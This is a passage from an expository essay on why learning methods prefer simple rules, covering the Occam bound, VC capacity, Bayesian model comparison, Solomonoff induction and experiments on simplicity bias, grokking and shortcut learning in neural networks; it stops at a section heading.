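Sterkenburg's *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) uses the example of an underwater camera that counts the sea bass passing through a river. The camera photographs whatever moves, and people label some photographs as sea bass or not. A learning method then chooses a rule that classifies the rest by two measurements, the main object's size and the picture's brightness. A rule's training error is the fraction of labelled photographs it gets wrong. Its true error is the probability that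 it gets a new photograph wrong, which nobody can observe directly.

### The Occam bound

Suppose somebody writes down a single rule before seeing any photographs, then tests it on m labelled ones drawn independently from the same source as the future ones. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the probability that the rule's training error and true error differ by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2mε²). With 10,000 photographs, the two errors differ by more than 0.014 in at most 5% of samples.

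But a learner tries many rules and keeps one that fits, and a bad rule may fit by luck. If a thousand people each toss a coin ten times, somebody will probably get ten heads. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. With infinitely many rules, an equal nonzero chance of failure for each would add up to infinity. So we cap the total chance of failure at δ and allow a rule whose description takes L bits a chance of δ × 2^(−L). By the Kraft inequality, these chances add up to at most δ.

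Setting 2e^(−2mε²) equal to δ × 2^(−L) and solving for ε gives each rule its own margin:

ε = √[(L × ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / 2m].

Under the Occam bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule's true error is at most its training error plus its margin. With m = 10,000 labelled photographs and δ = 0.05, a 100-bit rule has a margin of about 0.06 and a 1,000-bit rule about 0.19. If both rules classify all the labelled photographs correctly, the bound limits the shorter one's error rate on new photographs to about 6% and the longer one's to about 19%.

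At 10,000 bits the margin is 0.59, which is larger than the 0.5 error rate expected from guessing with a coin. A rule that memorises the labels needs about one bit per photograph, so L is about equal to m, and the margin stays above 0.58 however many photographs there are.

A learner can use the bound to choose the rule with the lowest total of training error plus margin, a method that Vapnik and Chervonenkis called structural risk minimisation. Suppose the 100-bit rule gets 10% of the labelled photographs wrong and the 1,000-bit rule gets none wrong. The totals are 0.16 and 0.19, so the learner chooses the shorter rule. With 100,000 photographs, the totals would be 0.12 and 0.06, and it would choose the longer one.

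Testing the learner's chosen rule on fresh photographs can also provide such a guarantee. Because the rule is fixed before the test, 10,000 fresh photographs give a margin of 0.014 even if the rule takes a billion bits to write down. A preference for short rules is most useful when there are too few labelled cases to set some aside for testing.

### What the bound depends on

The most important condition is that new cases come from the same distribution as the training cases. If the training photographs were taken in summer and the river turns brown in autumn, Hoeffding's inequality no longer connects the rule's training error to its errors on autumn photographs. The photographs must also be independent, since a thousand pictures of the same fish provide little more information than one. Sterkenburg cites Grünwald's opinion that the assumption can be quite realistic in some situations, but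 notes that Shafer is more sceptical.

As in MDL, one must fix the code before seeing the data. Otherwise, one could always find a rule that fits every photograph and then give it a one-bit codeword. The formula would produce a margin of 0.015, but that margin would be meaningless. For a similar reason, the 95% in the example applies to the whole procedure of sampling and choosing a rule. Sterkenburg warns that a further argument is needed to conclude that one particular rule, chosen from one particular sample, has a 95% probability of being accurate.

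The bound holds for any code fixed in advance, however odd. Someone could list 1,024 rules, each of which would fill a book in plain English, and number them with 10-bit codewords. Every rule on the list would have a margin of 0.023. In another code, "brighter than 0.5" might take a million bits, and the bound would then guarantee nothing about that rule, although the rule would be just as accurate. No code can give every rule a short codeword, because there are only 1,024 strings of 10 bits. A rule therefore gets a small margin by being on a short list drawn up in advance. Sterkenburg and colleagues quote Pearl's 1978 remark that the simplicity of the list's members is "only incidental".

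So the bound is not evidence that short rules tend to be true. Sterkenburg defends the more modest argument that a learner who wants guarantees of this kind has to give up some fit to the data in exchange for simplicity, and that wanting them is reasonable. He thinks the second premise is the weak point, because how far to pursue the guarantees depends on the problem. A biologist who knows that sea bass look different at every age may have good reason to start with a long list.

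### Few parameters, unlimited capacity

Counting bits is awkward when rules come in continuous families, such as all the straight lines that could separate sea bass from other objects on a chart of size against brightness. Statistical learning theory instead measures how flexible the whole family is. A family's capacity, or VC dimension, is the largest number of points that it can label in every possible way. Straight lines can label three points in all eight ways if the points are not in a line, but they can't label any four points in all sixteen ways. For example, no line separates one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair. The capacity of straight lines in the plane is therefore 3.

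The field's central theorem, due to Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is that training error is a reliable guide to true error for all the rules in a family at once if and only if the family's capacity is finite. The margin of error is roughly proportional to √(capacity/m), where m is the number of training examples. Unlike description length, capacity doesn't depend on the language used to describe the rules.

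The sine curves y = sin(αx) have infinite capacity even though they have only one parameter, α. For example, setting α to 1011π makes the curve negative at 0.1, positive at 0.01 and negative at 0.001. Reading the digits of 1011 from right to left and skipping the last, a 1 makes the curve negative at the next point and a 0 makes it positive. The same method works for any number of points placed in this way. Having one parameter doesn't make the curve simple, because the digits of that parameter encode the labels. A thousand arbitrary labels need a value of α about a thousand digits long, and a code that counted those digits would give the curve a suitably large margin.

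A family of rules can also be too small. If it contains only one rule, its capacity is zero and its guarantee is excellent, but there is nothing to learn and the rule may predict badly. Neural networks usually have far too much capacity for these guarantees to be useful, yet many of them predict well, and researchers disagree about why.

### Simplicity without a penalty

Bayesian model comparison can favour the less flexible of two models even when they start with equal probabilities. It scores a model M by the probability that M gave to the data D in advance, averaged over the possible values of its parameters θ:

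P(D | M) = ∫ P(D | θ, M) P(θ | M) dθ.

One model of a coin fixes the chance of heads at 1/2. A more flexible model allows any chance from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. The fair model gives every particular sequence of ten tosses a probability of 1/1,024. For a sequence with five heads, the flexible model's probability, averaged over the possible chances of heads, is 1/2,772, so the data favour the fair model by 2.7 to 1. The flexible model gives balanced sequences less probability because it gives more to lopsided ones. For a sequence with nine heads, its average is 1/110, and the data favour it by 9.3 to 1.

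The integral penalises a model for spreading its probability over many outcomes, which is different from penalising it for being complicated. A model on which the coin was bound to produce exactly the ten tosses observed has no adjustable parameters, and its likelihood is 1,024 times that of the fair coin. Only a low prior probability can offset this advantage. There are 1,024 such models, one for each possible sequence, and if they have equal priors that add up to the fair coin's, their low priors exactly cancel the advantage. So the integral provides only part of the preference for simplicity, and the prior has to provide the rest.

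Sterkenburg and colleagues make a similar point about PAC-Bayes bounds, which extend the Occam bound to learners with a prior. Researchers have obtained informative PAC-Bayes bounds for large neural networks. But the bounds are tight only when the models that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior, and that depends on the problem.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems make precise why a learner needs such assumptions. Suppose the river camera takes three new photographs. There are eight ways to label them, and if all eight are equally likely whatever the earlier labels were, every learning method gets 1.5 right on average, even one that always prefers the longest rule. In another version, every learning method has some distribution of cases on which it will probably do badly. Wolpert (1996) and others concluded from such results that a method's success depends on whether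 its assumptions suit its subject.

This is consistent with the Occam bound holding for every distribution, because the bound limits the gap between training error and true error. Both errors can be large even when the gap is small. If the labels are coin tosses, every short rule will get about half of the training cases wrong and about half of the new ones.

Sterkenburg and colleagues answer the pessimistic reading by arguing that a guarantee can be relative to a model class. A learner given any class of limited capacity will probably find a rule nearly as good as the best one in the class. If the best rule is wrong 30% of the time, the learner's choice will be about as poor, but this will probably show in its training error. The reply seems right to me, but it leaves the choice of class to the person who runs the method.

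Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues (2022), whose results Sterkenburg discusses, compared a learner that favours a simple class of rules with one that treats a simple and a complex class alike. They calculated an upper limit on the number of cases each learner needs to be sure of picking a rule from the right class. The limit was lower for the learner that favours simplicity if the truth lay in the simple class, and higher if it lay in the complex one. Because these are only upper limits, they do not prove that a preference for simplicity slows learning when the truth is complex. But giving some rules shorter codewords means giving others longer ones, and the learner gets a weaker guarantee if the true rule has one of the longer codewords.

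### Learning a pattern one case at a time

Solomonoff's weighted vote among programs doesn't require data sampled randomly from a fixed source. Suppose a 100-bit program generates the sequence. That program never makes a mistake, so it keeps its weight of 2^(−100). Whenever the vote gives the correct next bit a probability of a half or less, the surviving programs lose at least half of their total weight. The total starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 2^(−100), so this can happen at most 100 times, however long the sequence is. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives the general result that a weighted mixture's total extra loss, measured in bits, compared with any predictor in the mixture is at most −log₂ of that predictor's starting weight. If the source is random but computable, the mixture's forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

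The proof works for any positive weights, so it doesn't single out short programs. Weights on an infinite list must shrink towards zero for their sum to stay finite, but the larger weights could go to any programs. Choosing a universal machine is one way to decide which programs get them. If a second machine needs a 1,000-bit interpreter to run the first machine's programs, switching to it may raise the limit of 100 mistakes to 1,100. *Realism about the external world* (2026) reports that theorists usually consider the choice largely insignificant because the theorems hold for every machine. As a counterargument, *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites Leike and Hutter (2015), who showed that any policy can count as optimal on some universal machine.

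No one can run the method, either. Putnam proved in 1963 that no computable predictor succeeds on every computable sequence. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by running the predictor at each step and choosing a next bit to which it assigns a probability of at most one half. This sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns to predict it.

Gilboa and Samuelson (2009) argue in *Preferring Simplicity* that a learner needs some ordering of theories to learn at all. In their opening example, Lisa and Sally check whether a bus runs in successive 12-hour periods and record 0 1 0 1 0 1, where 1 means that it runs. Sally picks the simplest theory that fits, that the bus runs in every even-numbered period, so she expects no bus in the seventh period. Lisa accepts any theory that fits and picks the binary digits of 43/128, which are 0101011 followed by zeros, so she expects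 a bus in the seventh period and none after that.

Suppose the true pattern is on a countable list of deterministic theories, and every finite record fits some theory on the list. Sally always uses the simplest theory that the record hasn't refuted. Only finitely many theories come before the true one in her order, and each either makes the same predictions as the true one or eventually fails, so in the long run she is always right. Lisa, who has no ordering, is right half the time, assuming she is as likely to pick a theory that predicts a bus as one that predicts none.

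Lisa could do as well with any ordering that places only finitely many theories ahead of each one as she could by ranking theories by simplicity. She could put 43/128 at the top of her list, discard it after the seventh period and move on to the next theory. Without an ordering, she chooses afresh every time and may abandon the true theory after finding it. Gilboa and Samuelson show that she could also succeed by keeping each theory until it fails, if she draws replacements from a fixed distribution that gives every theory some chance. Their argument therefore supports searching in a stable order, and simplicity is a convenient way to set one.

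Testing theories one at a time can also be very slow. If the true theory has a 20-bit codeword, about a million others could come before it, and Sally could make a mistake with each one, whereas Solomonoff's weighted vote would be wrong at most 20 times.

Noise makes prediction harder, because even the true theory will sometimes be wrong. Sally must then accept theories with imperfect records, and Gilboa and Samuelson construct a case in which this leads her to keep predicting wrongly. She switches among a group of simple theories, each of which predicts wrongly while she is using it and regains a good record while she is using another. Gilboa and Samuelson's remedy is to prefer theories whose records have been consistently good over those whose records are good only at the moment.

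### Fewest changes of mind

The philosopher Kevin Kelly justifies Occam's razor by counting how often a scientist retracts a conclusion. The forum post *Kevin T. Kelly's Ockham Efficiency Theorem* explains his idea with a game in which a player called Nature reveals new kinds of particle one at a time. There are finitely many kinds, but the scientist doesn't know how many. If she always announces the number seen so far, she changes her mind once for each new kind. If she announces 12 after seeing only 11, she may be wrong for ever unless she is willing to go back to 11. Nature can hide the twelfth kind until she does and then reveal it, so that she changes her mind more often than she needed to.

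Kelly's argument doesn't assume that the world is simple. In this sense, a theory is simpler than another if the more complex one can imitate it for a while, but not the reverse. For example, a world with 12 particles can look like a world with 11, but a world with 11 can't look like one with 12. Commenters on the post objected that the game seems designed to suit the strategy. One pointed out that if a device has emitted a particle every ten seconds for a million seconds, Kelly's razor gives no reason to expect another particle in the next ten seconds.

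Minimising retractions is also a strange goal when mistakes are dangerous. Under Kelly's rule, an inspector who has found three cracks in an aircraft wing would report that there are exactly three. She would never have to withdraw a false alarm, but passengers would be safer if she kept looking, because there could be more cracks.

### The errors that matter for safety

None of these guarantees protects a system whose conditions change after training. The Occam bound and the capacity theorem assume that the distribution of cases stays the same. If 10% of the cases in use are of a kind that never occurred in training, a rule could get all of those wrong, however large its margin. Solomonoff's method and Sally's ordering allow for change, but guarantee only that mistakes will be few in total or rare in the long run. A program that prints a million zeros and then ones is short, yet a learner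 who has seen only the zeros will almost certainly expect another zero at the point of change. A program that predicts well for years can keep much of its weight until it fails on one critical occasion.

Every error also counts equally in these guarantees. One can rewrite the Occam bound to weight errors by severity, but the margin then grows in proportion to the severity of the worst possible error. If the worst error is 1,000 times as severe as an ordinary one, the margin of 0.06 for a 100-bit rule becomes 60 times the severity of an ordinary error.

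Suppose a pump controller needs its dose limit in one case out of 100,000. A training set of 10,000 cases has about a 90% chance of containing no such case. If it contains none, the controller with the limit and a shorter one without it will have the same training error, and a learner that prefers simplicity will choose the shorter one. Their true error rates differ by at most 0.00001, so the bound can hold for both, but each extra error the shorter controller makes is an overdose.

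## Do neural networks already prefer simple solutions?

Training can favour simple rules even when nobody has added a complexity penalty or chosen a prior. Neural networks often have far more weights than training examples. Such a network could fit its examples in countless ways, most of which would fail on new cases, yet training usually finds a fit that works well on them. Many researchers attribute this to a simplicity bias, an unplanned inductive bias towards simple functions. There is good evidence that this bias exists, but researchers agree much less on why it should help.

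Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that a network able to memorise random labels can still classify new photographs well when trained on real ones. They gave a random label to every training photograph in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as cats, ships and trucks. The labels no longer had anything to do with the photographs, but a network with about 1.6 million weights still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, and training took only slightly longer than usual. On test photographs it scored 9.8%, about what guessing would give. With the real labels, the same network also reached 100% in training but scored 86% on the test photographs. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, a network memorised random labels for 95% of about a million pictures.

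These results show that training can reach more than a small family of rules, because a small family could not have fitted random labels and the training error would have stayed high. The guarantees for families of limited capacity therefore don't apply.

Explicit regularisers don't explain the good test scores either. The 86% came from a network trained without weight decay and without random cropping, which varies the training pictures by cutting them differently. With both switched on, the score was 89%. Weight decay contributed almost nothing to this, and when cropping was already on, adding weight decay lowered the score by a quarter of a point. On ImageNet, a network with its regularisers on still memorised about 90% of the random labels. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for good performance on new cases. (One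 older network, AlexNet, did fail to fit random labels with weight decay on, so the penalty sometimes matters.)

There are 10^100 ways to label 100 test photographs using ten categories, and only one is entirely right. A flexible enough network can produce almost any of these labellings and still score perfectly on its training data, so something other than training accuracy must be leading networks to the good ones.

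### The smallest weights that fit

In linear regression, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, one can work out exactly what does the steering. Suppose a receipt shows 1 kilo of apples and 2 kilos of pears for 5 euros, and we want the price of each fruit. Any prices with

w₁ + 2w₂ = 5

fit the receipt perfectly. Apples could cost 5 euros a kilo and pears nothing, or apples 3 and pears 1, or apples 1 and pears 2.

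If a receipt shows that one apple and two pears cost 5 euros, a model can learn the two prices as weights w₁ and w₂ by gradient descent on the loss ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)². The gradient is (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5) × (1, 2), so each step changes the pear price twice as much as the apple price. If both prices start at zero, the pear price is always twice the apple price, so gradient descent ends with apples at 1 euro and pears at 2. The squares of these weights add up to 5, which is less than for any other perfect fit. Prices of 3 and 1, for example, give 10.

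The same reasoning works for any number of examples. If a linear model has several perfect fits, gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, known as the minimum-norm solution. It needs no penalty to do this, because each step only adds or subtracts multiples of the training inputs. But the result depends on the starting point. If the apple price starts at 3 and the pear price at 0, gradient descent stops at 3.4 and 0.8, the perfect fit nearest to that start.

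This may be one reason why enlarging a model can improve its predictions. A model with no weight for pears has to price apples at 5 euros, which gives a squared weight of 25. Adding a weight for pears reduces the sum of the squared weights to 5. Belkin and colleagues (2019) found that as they enlarged their models, the test error fell, then rose until the models could just fit the training data perfectly, and then fell again. They called this double descent. Their explanation is that when a larger family of functions includes a smaller one, its smoothest perfect fit is at least as smooth as the smaller family's, and often smoother.

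But which prices count as smallest depends on the units. If the greengrocer records pears in 10-kilo crates, the receipt shows 0.2 crates, and gradient descent from zero ends at about 4.81 euros per kilo of apples and 0.96 euros per crate of pears. Both these prices and the earlier per-kilo prices reproduce the receipt. For 2 kilos of apples and 1 kilo of pears, however, the per-kilo prices predict 4 euros and the new prices predict about 9.70. Similarly, which program is shortest depends on the programming language.

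A deep network's outputs are not a linear function of its weights, so the proof doesn't carry over directly. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that it doesn't explain why some network designs generalise better than others.

### What networks compute with random weights

One can also look for a simplicity bias before any training, by giving a network random weights and checking which function it computes. Mingard and colleagues did this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, using functions that turn seven bits into one. There are 128 possible inputs, so each function can be written as a string of 128 one-bit answers, and there are 2^128 such functions, or about 3 × 10^38. The researchers estimated a function's Kolmogorov complexity, K, by measuring how well a standard compression method shortens its string.

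They drew 100 million random settings of the weights for a ten-layer network. Simple functions came up repeatedly, whereas if all functions had been equally likely, almost certainly none would have come up twice. A function's probability was roughly proportional to 2^(−K). Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis had reported a similar pattern in 2018 for networks of ReLU units, the common type that outputs either zero or its input.

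Part of the reason is probably that many different settings of the weights produce the same simple function. A network answers 0 to every input as long as its output stays below a threshold, and a wide range of weights will ensure that. For an irregular function, the output has to fall on the correct side of the threshold for each of 128 inputs. The resulting distribution over functions resembles the Solomonoff prior, with random weights in place of coin flips.

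The strength of the bias matters because complex functions far outnumber simple ones. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability of about 2^(−K), these cancel out, and a random network is about as likely to compute something simple as something complex. If the probability fell only as 2^(−0.9K), a random network would be 32 times as likely to compute a function of 100 bits as one of 50 bits.

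Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias toward simple functions in networks with tanh units, whose output follows an S-shaped curve, by drawing the starting weights from a distribution eight times as wide. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. But the average function is so unlikely that a given simple function would come up only about three times in 10^14 draws, and nearly all the functions drawn were complex.

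They then trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the 64 training answers, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than chance on the rest. When the target function was simple, the version with the strong bias made far fewer test errors than the one with the weak bias. Its advantage shrank as the target became more complex, and both did badly on very complex targets. Because the two versions differed only in their starting weights, these results are better evidence that the bias causes good generalisation than earlier findings that the two occur in the same networks.

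The bias also led to a characteristic mistake. Across 1,000 training runs, the strongly biased network learned many different functions, and the most common one was typically simpler than the target. An observer could therefore forecast roughly how complex the learned function would be without knowing which function it was. Mingard and colleagues made such forecasts by multiplying the share of random networks at each level of complexity by the chance that a function at that level fits the training data. For example, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has about a 0.1% chance of getting 64 randomly chosen examples right (0.9^64). The forecasts closely matched the trained networks' results.

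The evidence is less direct for larger networks because nobody can list all the functions they might compute. Starting weights drawn from a wider distribution again led to worse test results on CIFAR-10 and on a collection of handwritten digits. On the digits, untrained networks with such weights also computed more complex functions.

### Architecture, activation function or training

Researchers disagree about where the bias comes from. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (Lai and Jin, 2025) reviews several of the competing results. Kalimeris and colleagues found that networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples, first learn something close to a linear rule and only later become more complex. This suggests that training is responsible. But Chiang and colleagues reached similar test accuracy with training methods that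 use no gradients. Geiping and colleagues used the whole training set at every step and reached 95.67% accuracy on CIFAR-10, matching a well-tuned standard method, although they used explicit regularisation to replace whatever the small batches had contributed. Teney and colleagues trace the bias to activation functions such as ReLU, which determine each unit's output, because networks with random weights already show it.

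The findings conflict less than they seem to, because training may strengthen a bias that existed before it or add others. Mingard and colleagues report that stochastic gradient descent finds roughly the same functions as drawing random weights until a network fits the data. But they suspect that much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4 comes from further biases that the training method introduces.

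If activation functions are part of the cause, engineers can adjust the bias by changing them. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang, Wang and Sun, 2025) tests this on CLIP models, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with text. The paper divides a model's sensitivity to gradual changes across a picture by its sensitivity to fine detail, and treats a high ratio as a strong simplicity bias. Smoothing the sharp corner in the ReLU function raised this ratio from 1.59 to as much as 2.42 in ResNet-50, a widely used image network.

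With a moderately smoothed function, ResNet-50's average accuracy on CIFAR-10 and two related test sets rose from 90.7% to 92.1%. Further smoothing lowered it. On a collection of wildlife photographs, slight smoothing raised the network's average score from 34.9 to 36.6, but all of this gain came from pictures like those in training. The score on a different kind of picture fell from 27.4 to 27.0. A second type of network, which already had a stronger simplicity bias, got its best average on the wildlife photographs when Chang and colleagues weakened that bias.

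The stronger bias also made the network easier to attack. Chang and colleagues altered the pixels of CIFAR-10 pictures very slightly, choosing the changes most likely to cause errors. Under one standard attack, ResNet-50 got 41% of the altered pictures right with the ordinary activation function, but only 27% with the smoothing that had worked best on unaltered pictures. It also did worse with that smoothing under the four other attacks they tried. The gain on unaltered pictures was about one percentage point, which would be too small to outweigh these losses for anyone worried about deliberate misuse.

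### When weight decay picks the winner

Weight decay made little difference to the photograph classifiers, but in small arithmetic tasks it can determine which solution a network learns. In 2021 Power and colleagues described what they called grokking, in which a network learns its training examples perfectly while failing on new ones, then much later, with no change in the data, begins to get the new ones right.

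*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) studies this mainly with addition on a clock face of 113 hours, where 100 + 20 makes 7. The network is trained on only some of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It can memorise the answers to those pairs or learn a general method, which Nanda and colleagues (2023) had identified as a calculation with trigonometric functions. The paper calls the internal mechanism for either approach a circuit. Both circuits give perfect training accuracy, and a network can contain a mixture of the two.

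After a network answers every training example correctly, it can still lower its loss by becoming more confident, which means raising the score of the correct answer further above the others. This takes larger weights, which weight decay penalises. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same scores with smaller weights. Suppose that, for equally confident answers, the memorising circuit needs weights whose squares add up to 900, while the general method needs only 400. With λ = 0.001, the weight decay terms (λ/2) × Σw² are 0.45 and 0.2. Gradient descent can then reduce the total loss by strengthening the general method and weakening the memorising circuit.

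The delay arises because the network learns the memorising circuit faster than the general one. Varma and colleagues checked this reasoning in a simulation where gradient descent could adjust the strengths of two ready-made circuits. When the general circuit was more efficient but slower to learn, the test error fell late, as in grokking. It never fell when the general circuit was less efficient, and it fell immediately when the network learned both circuits equally fast.

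Memorising needs larger weights with every pair added to the training set, whereas a general method needs weights of the same size for 1,000 pairs as for 10,000. So there should be a critical data size at which the two are equally efficient. Weight decay should favour memorising below that size, even though the general method also gets every training answer right.

Varma and colleagues tested memorising and general solutions separately. They trained some networks on random labels, which forced them to memorise, and others on enough data that the general method took over. As the data grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to reach the same scores, while the others did not. Results varied a lot between runs, and some memorising networks needed smaller weights than some of the general ones.

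Their theory also implied that a network could lose a general method it had already learned. They trained a network on all 12,769 pairs until it was always right, then continued training it on a small subset of them. Below a certain subset size, its accuracy on the pairs left out fell abruptly from nearly perfect to nearly zero. They called this ungrokking and reproduced it on many other tasks. The strength of the weight decay made almost no difference to the final accuracy. In this respect weight decay works much like a simplicity tie-break, since any positive penalty on weights is enough to decide between circuits with equal training accuracy.

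Ungrokking resembles the loss of threats in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Rubinstein's players drop a punishment state because current play doesn't use it, and the network loses its ability to add pairs outside its current training set because that set doesn't require it. An engineer who checked only the smaller training set would see no errors that reveal the loss. The addition experiments don't show whether this also happens when companies retrain large models on small, specialised data sets.

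Close to the critical size, a network might also end up with a mixture of both circuits. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs each, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least 6 clearly finished with middling accuracy on new pairs, including one at 83%. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data before getting every new pair right.

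They acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete, because grokking also occurs without weight decay, although it is slower and often harder to produce. They suggest that gradient descent also favours efficient circuits in some other way. The addition task is also unusual because it has two very different solutions with nothing in between. A language model needs many circuits for tasks such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and few of them are perfectly accurate on their part of the data.

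### Why the simpler fit should be the better one

The theory of circuit efficiency explains why the more efficient circuit predicts better in this task: a method for adding works on new pairs, unlike a list of answers. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no such reason is available for neural networks in general. They say the usual explanation of the networks' success has three parts: training selects one of many perfect fits, the selected fit is simple in some sense (it has small weights, is smooth or has low Kolmogorov complexity), and simple fits predict well. The experiments with random weights support the first two claims, but the third is an assumption.

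Classical theorems about capacity concern whole classes of models, whose members need not be simple. Newer explanations rely instead on the simplicity of the one model that training selects from a huge class. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem that links this kind of simplicity to good predictions. They think the word "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption look like a familiar methodological principle.

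The classical theorems can't easily fill the gap when the data are noisy. Suppose 10% of all labels are wrong at random, so even the best possible rule disagrees with 10% of new labels. A network that fits its training labels perfectly then has a training error of zero and a true error of at least 10%, however large the training set. No theorem can guarantee a difference of less than ten percentage points between the two.

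One could reply by citing the PAC-Bayes bounds for trained networks, but these are tight only if the chosen prior suits the problem. Lotfi and colleagues (2022), who proved some of these bounds, expect the prior to suit real problems because real data sets contain so much structure. That may well be true, but it is a claim about the data and doesn't follow from the theorem. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that other guarantees use the size of a trained network's weights, but only to pick out the class of networks with weights no larger than that, and that these guarantees usually give no useful bound for networks that fit their training data perfectly.

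Another reply is that the world itself is simple. The philosopher E. K. Chen (2025) proposes that we accept a preference for simple laws of nature as a basic principle of induction, with no deeper justification. Mingard and colleagues suggest, based on the success of neural networks in science, that the networks' biases reflect something deep about nature. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that if this success is our evidence that the world is simple, we can't also use the simplicity of the world to explain the success.

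The simplicity may instead come from the data. People decide what to photograph, which pictures to keep and how to categorise them, and these choices may leave patterns that are easy to find. This explanation seems plausible for a curated dataset such as CIFAR-10, but less convincing for language models, whose training text comes largely from the internet and is much less curated.

The remaining option is to defend the bias towards simplicity separately for each subject. Batterman and Woodward (2025) argue that photographs of the real world have particular statistical regularities that deep networks are well suited to exploiting. Defending the bias this way fits the experiments better than a general principle does. Mingard and colleagues' strongly biased network did well on simple targets and badly on very complex ones, and Chang and colleagues' image models did best with different amounts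 of bias on different image collections.

It also means that success in one field is weak evidence of success in another. Teney and colleagues (2025) found that ReLU networks have a nearly ideal bias for classifying images but a poor one for data in tables. A hospital that wants to predict complications from a table of blood tests would have to check whether the bias suits its own data, even if the same kind of network reads X-rays well.

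## What happens when the simplest fit is not the intended one?

Testing a network on a hospital's past patients won't reveal flaws that those patients don't expose. Suppose the hospital moved every high-risk patient to the same ward. A rule based on the ward number might then predict complications as well as one based on blood tests, until the hospital rearranged its wards. The ward number is a shortcut, a simple feature that predicts the training labels but fails when conditions change. Neural networks often learn shortcuts, probably in part because of their built-in bias towards simplicity.

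### Birds on the wrong background

The standard example is Waterbirds, an image dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of one set of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. *Just Train Twice* (2021) explains that 95% of the water birds in the training pictures are on water and 95% of the land birds are on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a water bird on land. In the test pictures, each kind of bird is split equally between the two backgrounds.

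A standard image network learned to classify every training picture correctly. On new pictures mixed in the same proportions as the training set, it classified 97.3% correctly. But it scored only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The average barely reflects this because the rare combinations contribute so little to it.

Sagawa and colleagues then strengthened the complexity penalty, raising the weight decay coefficient from 0.0001 to 1. Average accuracy fell slightly, to 95.7%, but accuracy on the worst combination fell to 21.3%. Under this penalty the network could no longer fit every training picture, and getting the rare ones wrong raised its average loss the least. Even on the training pictures, its accuracy on the worst combination was only 35.7%. Stopping training early, which also limits how closely a network fits its data, lowered test accuracy on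 the worst combination to 6.7%.

The same strong penalty helped when the researchers changed what the network was training for. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all pictures. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, instead minimises the average loss of whichever group is currently doing worst. With ordinary weight decay it scored 76.9% on the worst group, and with strong weight decay 84.6%. The penalty forced the network to give something up in both cases, but under group DRO it couldn't give up the water birds on land. (On a language task, stronger weight decay brought no such benefit.)

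Group DRO needs someone to specify which groups matter, and it needs training examples from each. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) repeated the experiment without any of the mismatched pictures, and Group DRO's accuracy on the worst group fell from about 82% to about 28%. If every water bird in training is on water, a rule that uses only the background makes no errors in any group, so minimising the worst group's loss can't penalise that rule. The information that the bird matters and the background doesn't has to come from outside the original labels. The paper gets it from 287 extra samples that mark roughly where the bird is. These are used to train a detector that separates birds from backgrounds, so that a program can swap the backgrounds and create the missing pictures.

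### Ignoring all but the simplest feature

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed early on how strong the preference for simple features can be, in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They needed data in which one feature was simpler than another by definition, so they measured a feature's complexity by the smallest number of straight cuts needed to separate the two classes as well as that feature allows.

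Each example in one of their data sets consists of 50 numbers. The first number is positive for one class and negative for the other, so one cut separates the classes. Each of the other 49 falls into one of five bands that alternate between the classes, so separating them takes four cuts. Any one of the 50 numbers predicts the label perfectly. An engineer might hope that a large network would use many of them, because a change to one number would then be less likely to fool it.

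The trained networks used only the first of the 50 numbers in each example. When Shah and colleagues shuffled that number among the test examples, so that it no longer matched the labels, the networks did no better than chance. When they shuffled the other 49 instead, accuracy did not change. The researchers got the same result with pictures that had a handwritten digit in one half and a vehicle in the other. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, and the networks used only the digit. A network like this remains confident when the vehicle contradicts the digit, so its users can't detect the problem from its confidence.

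In another version, the simple number carried no information for a tenth of the examples. A rule that uses it alone can be right at most 95% of the time, while a rule that uses any one of the banded numbers can still reach 100%. The networks relied on the simple number anyway, so the bias made them less accurate even on data like those in training. Training on examples deliberately altered to cause errors is a common remedy, but it could also fail. So could averaging the outputs of several networks, another common remedy, which can't help much if every network has learned the same shortcut.

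These data sets deliberately exaggerate the problem. Morwani, Batra and colleagues point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) that such demonstrations use partly artificial data because nobody has a general and rigorous definition of a feature. In ordinary photographs, the simpler function can also be the more robust one. When Chang and colleagues tested their CLIP models on pictures degraded by fog, snow, blur and similar damage, a moderately stronger simplicity bias raised ResNet-50's average accuracy from 79.7% to 81.3%. A still stronger bias lowered it to 78.6%, mainly because accuracy on one kind of grainy noise fell from 39% to 26%.

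### How the amount of data changes the choice

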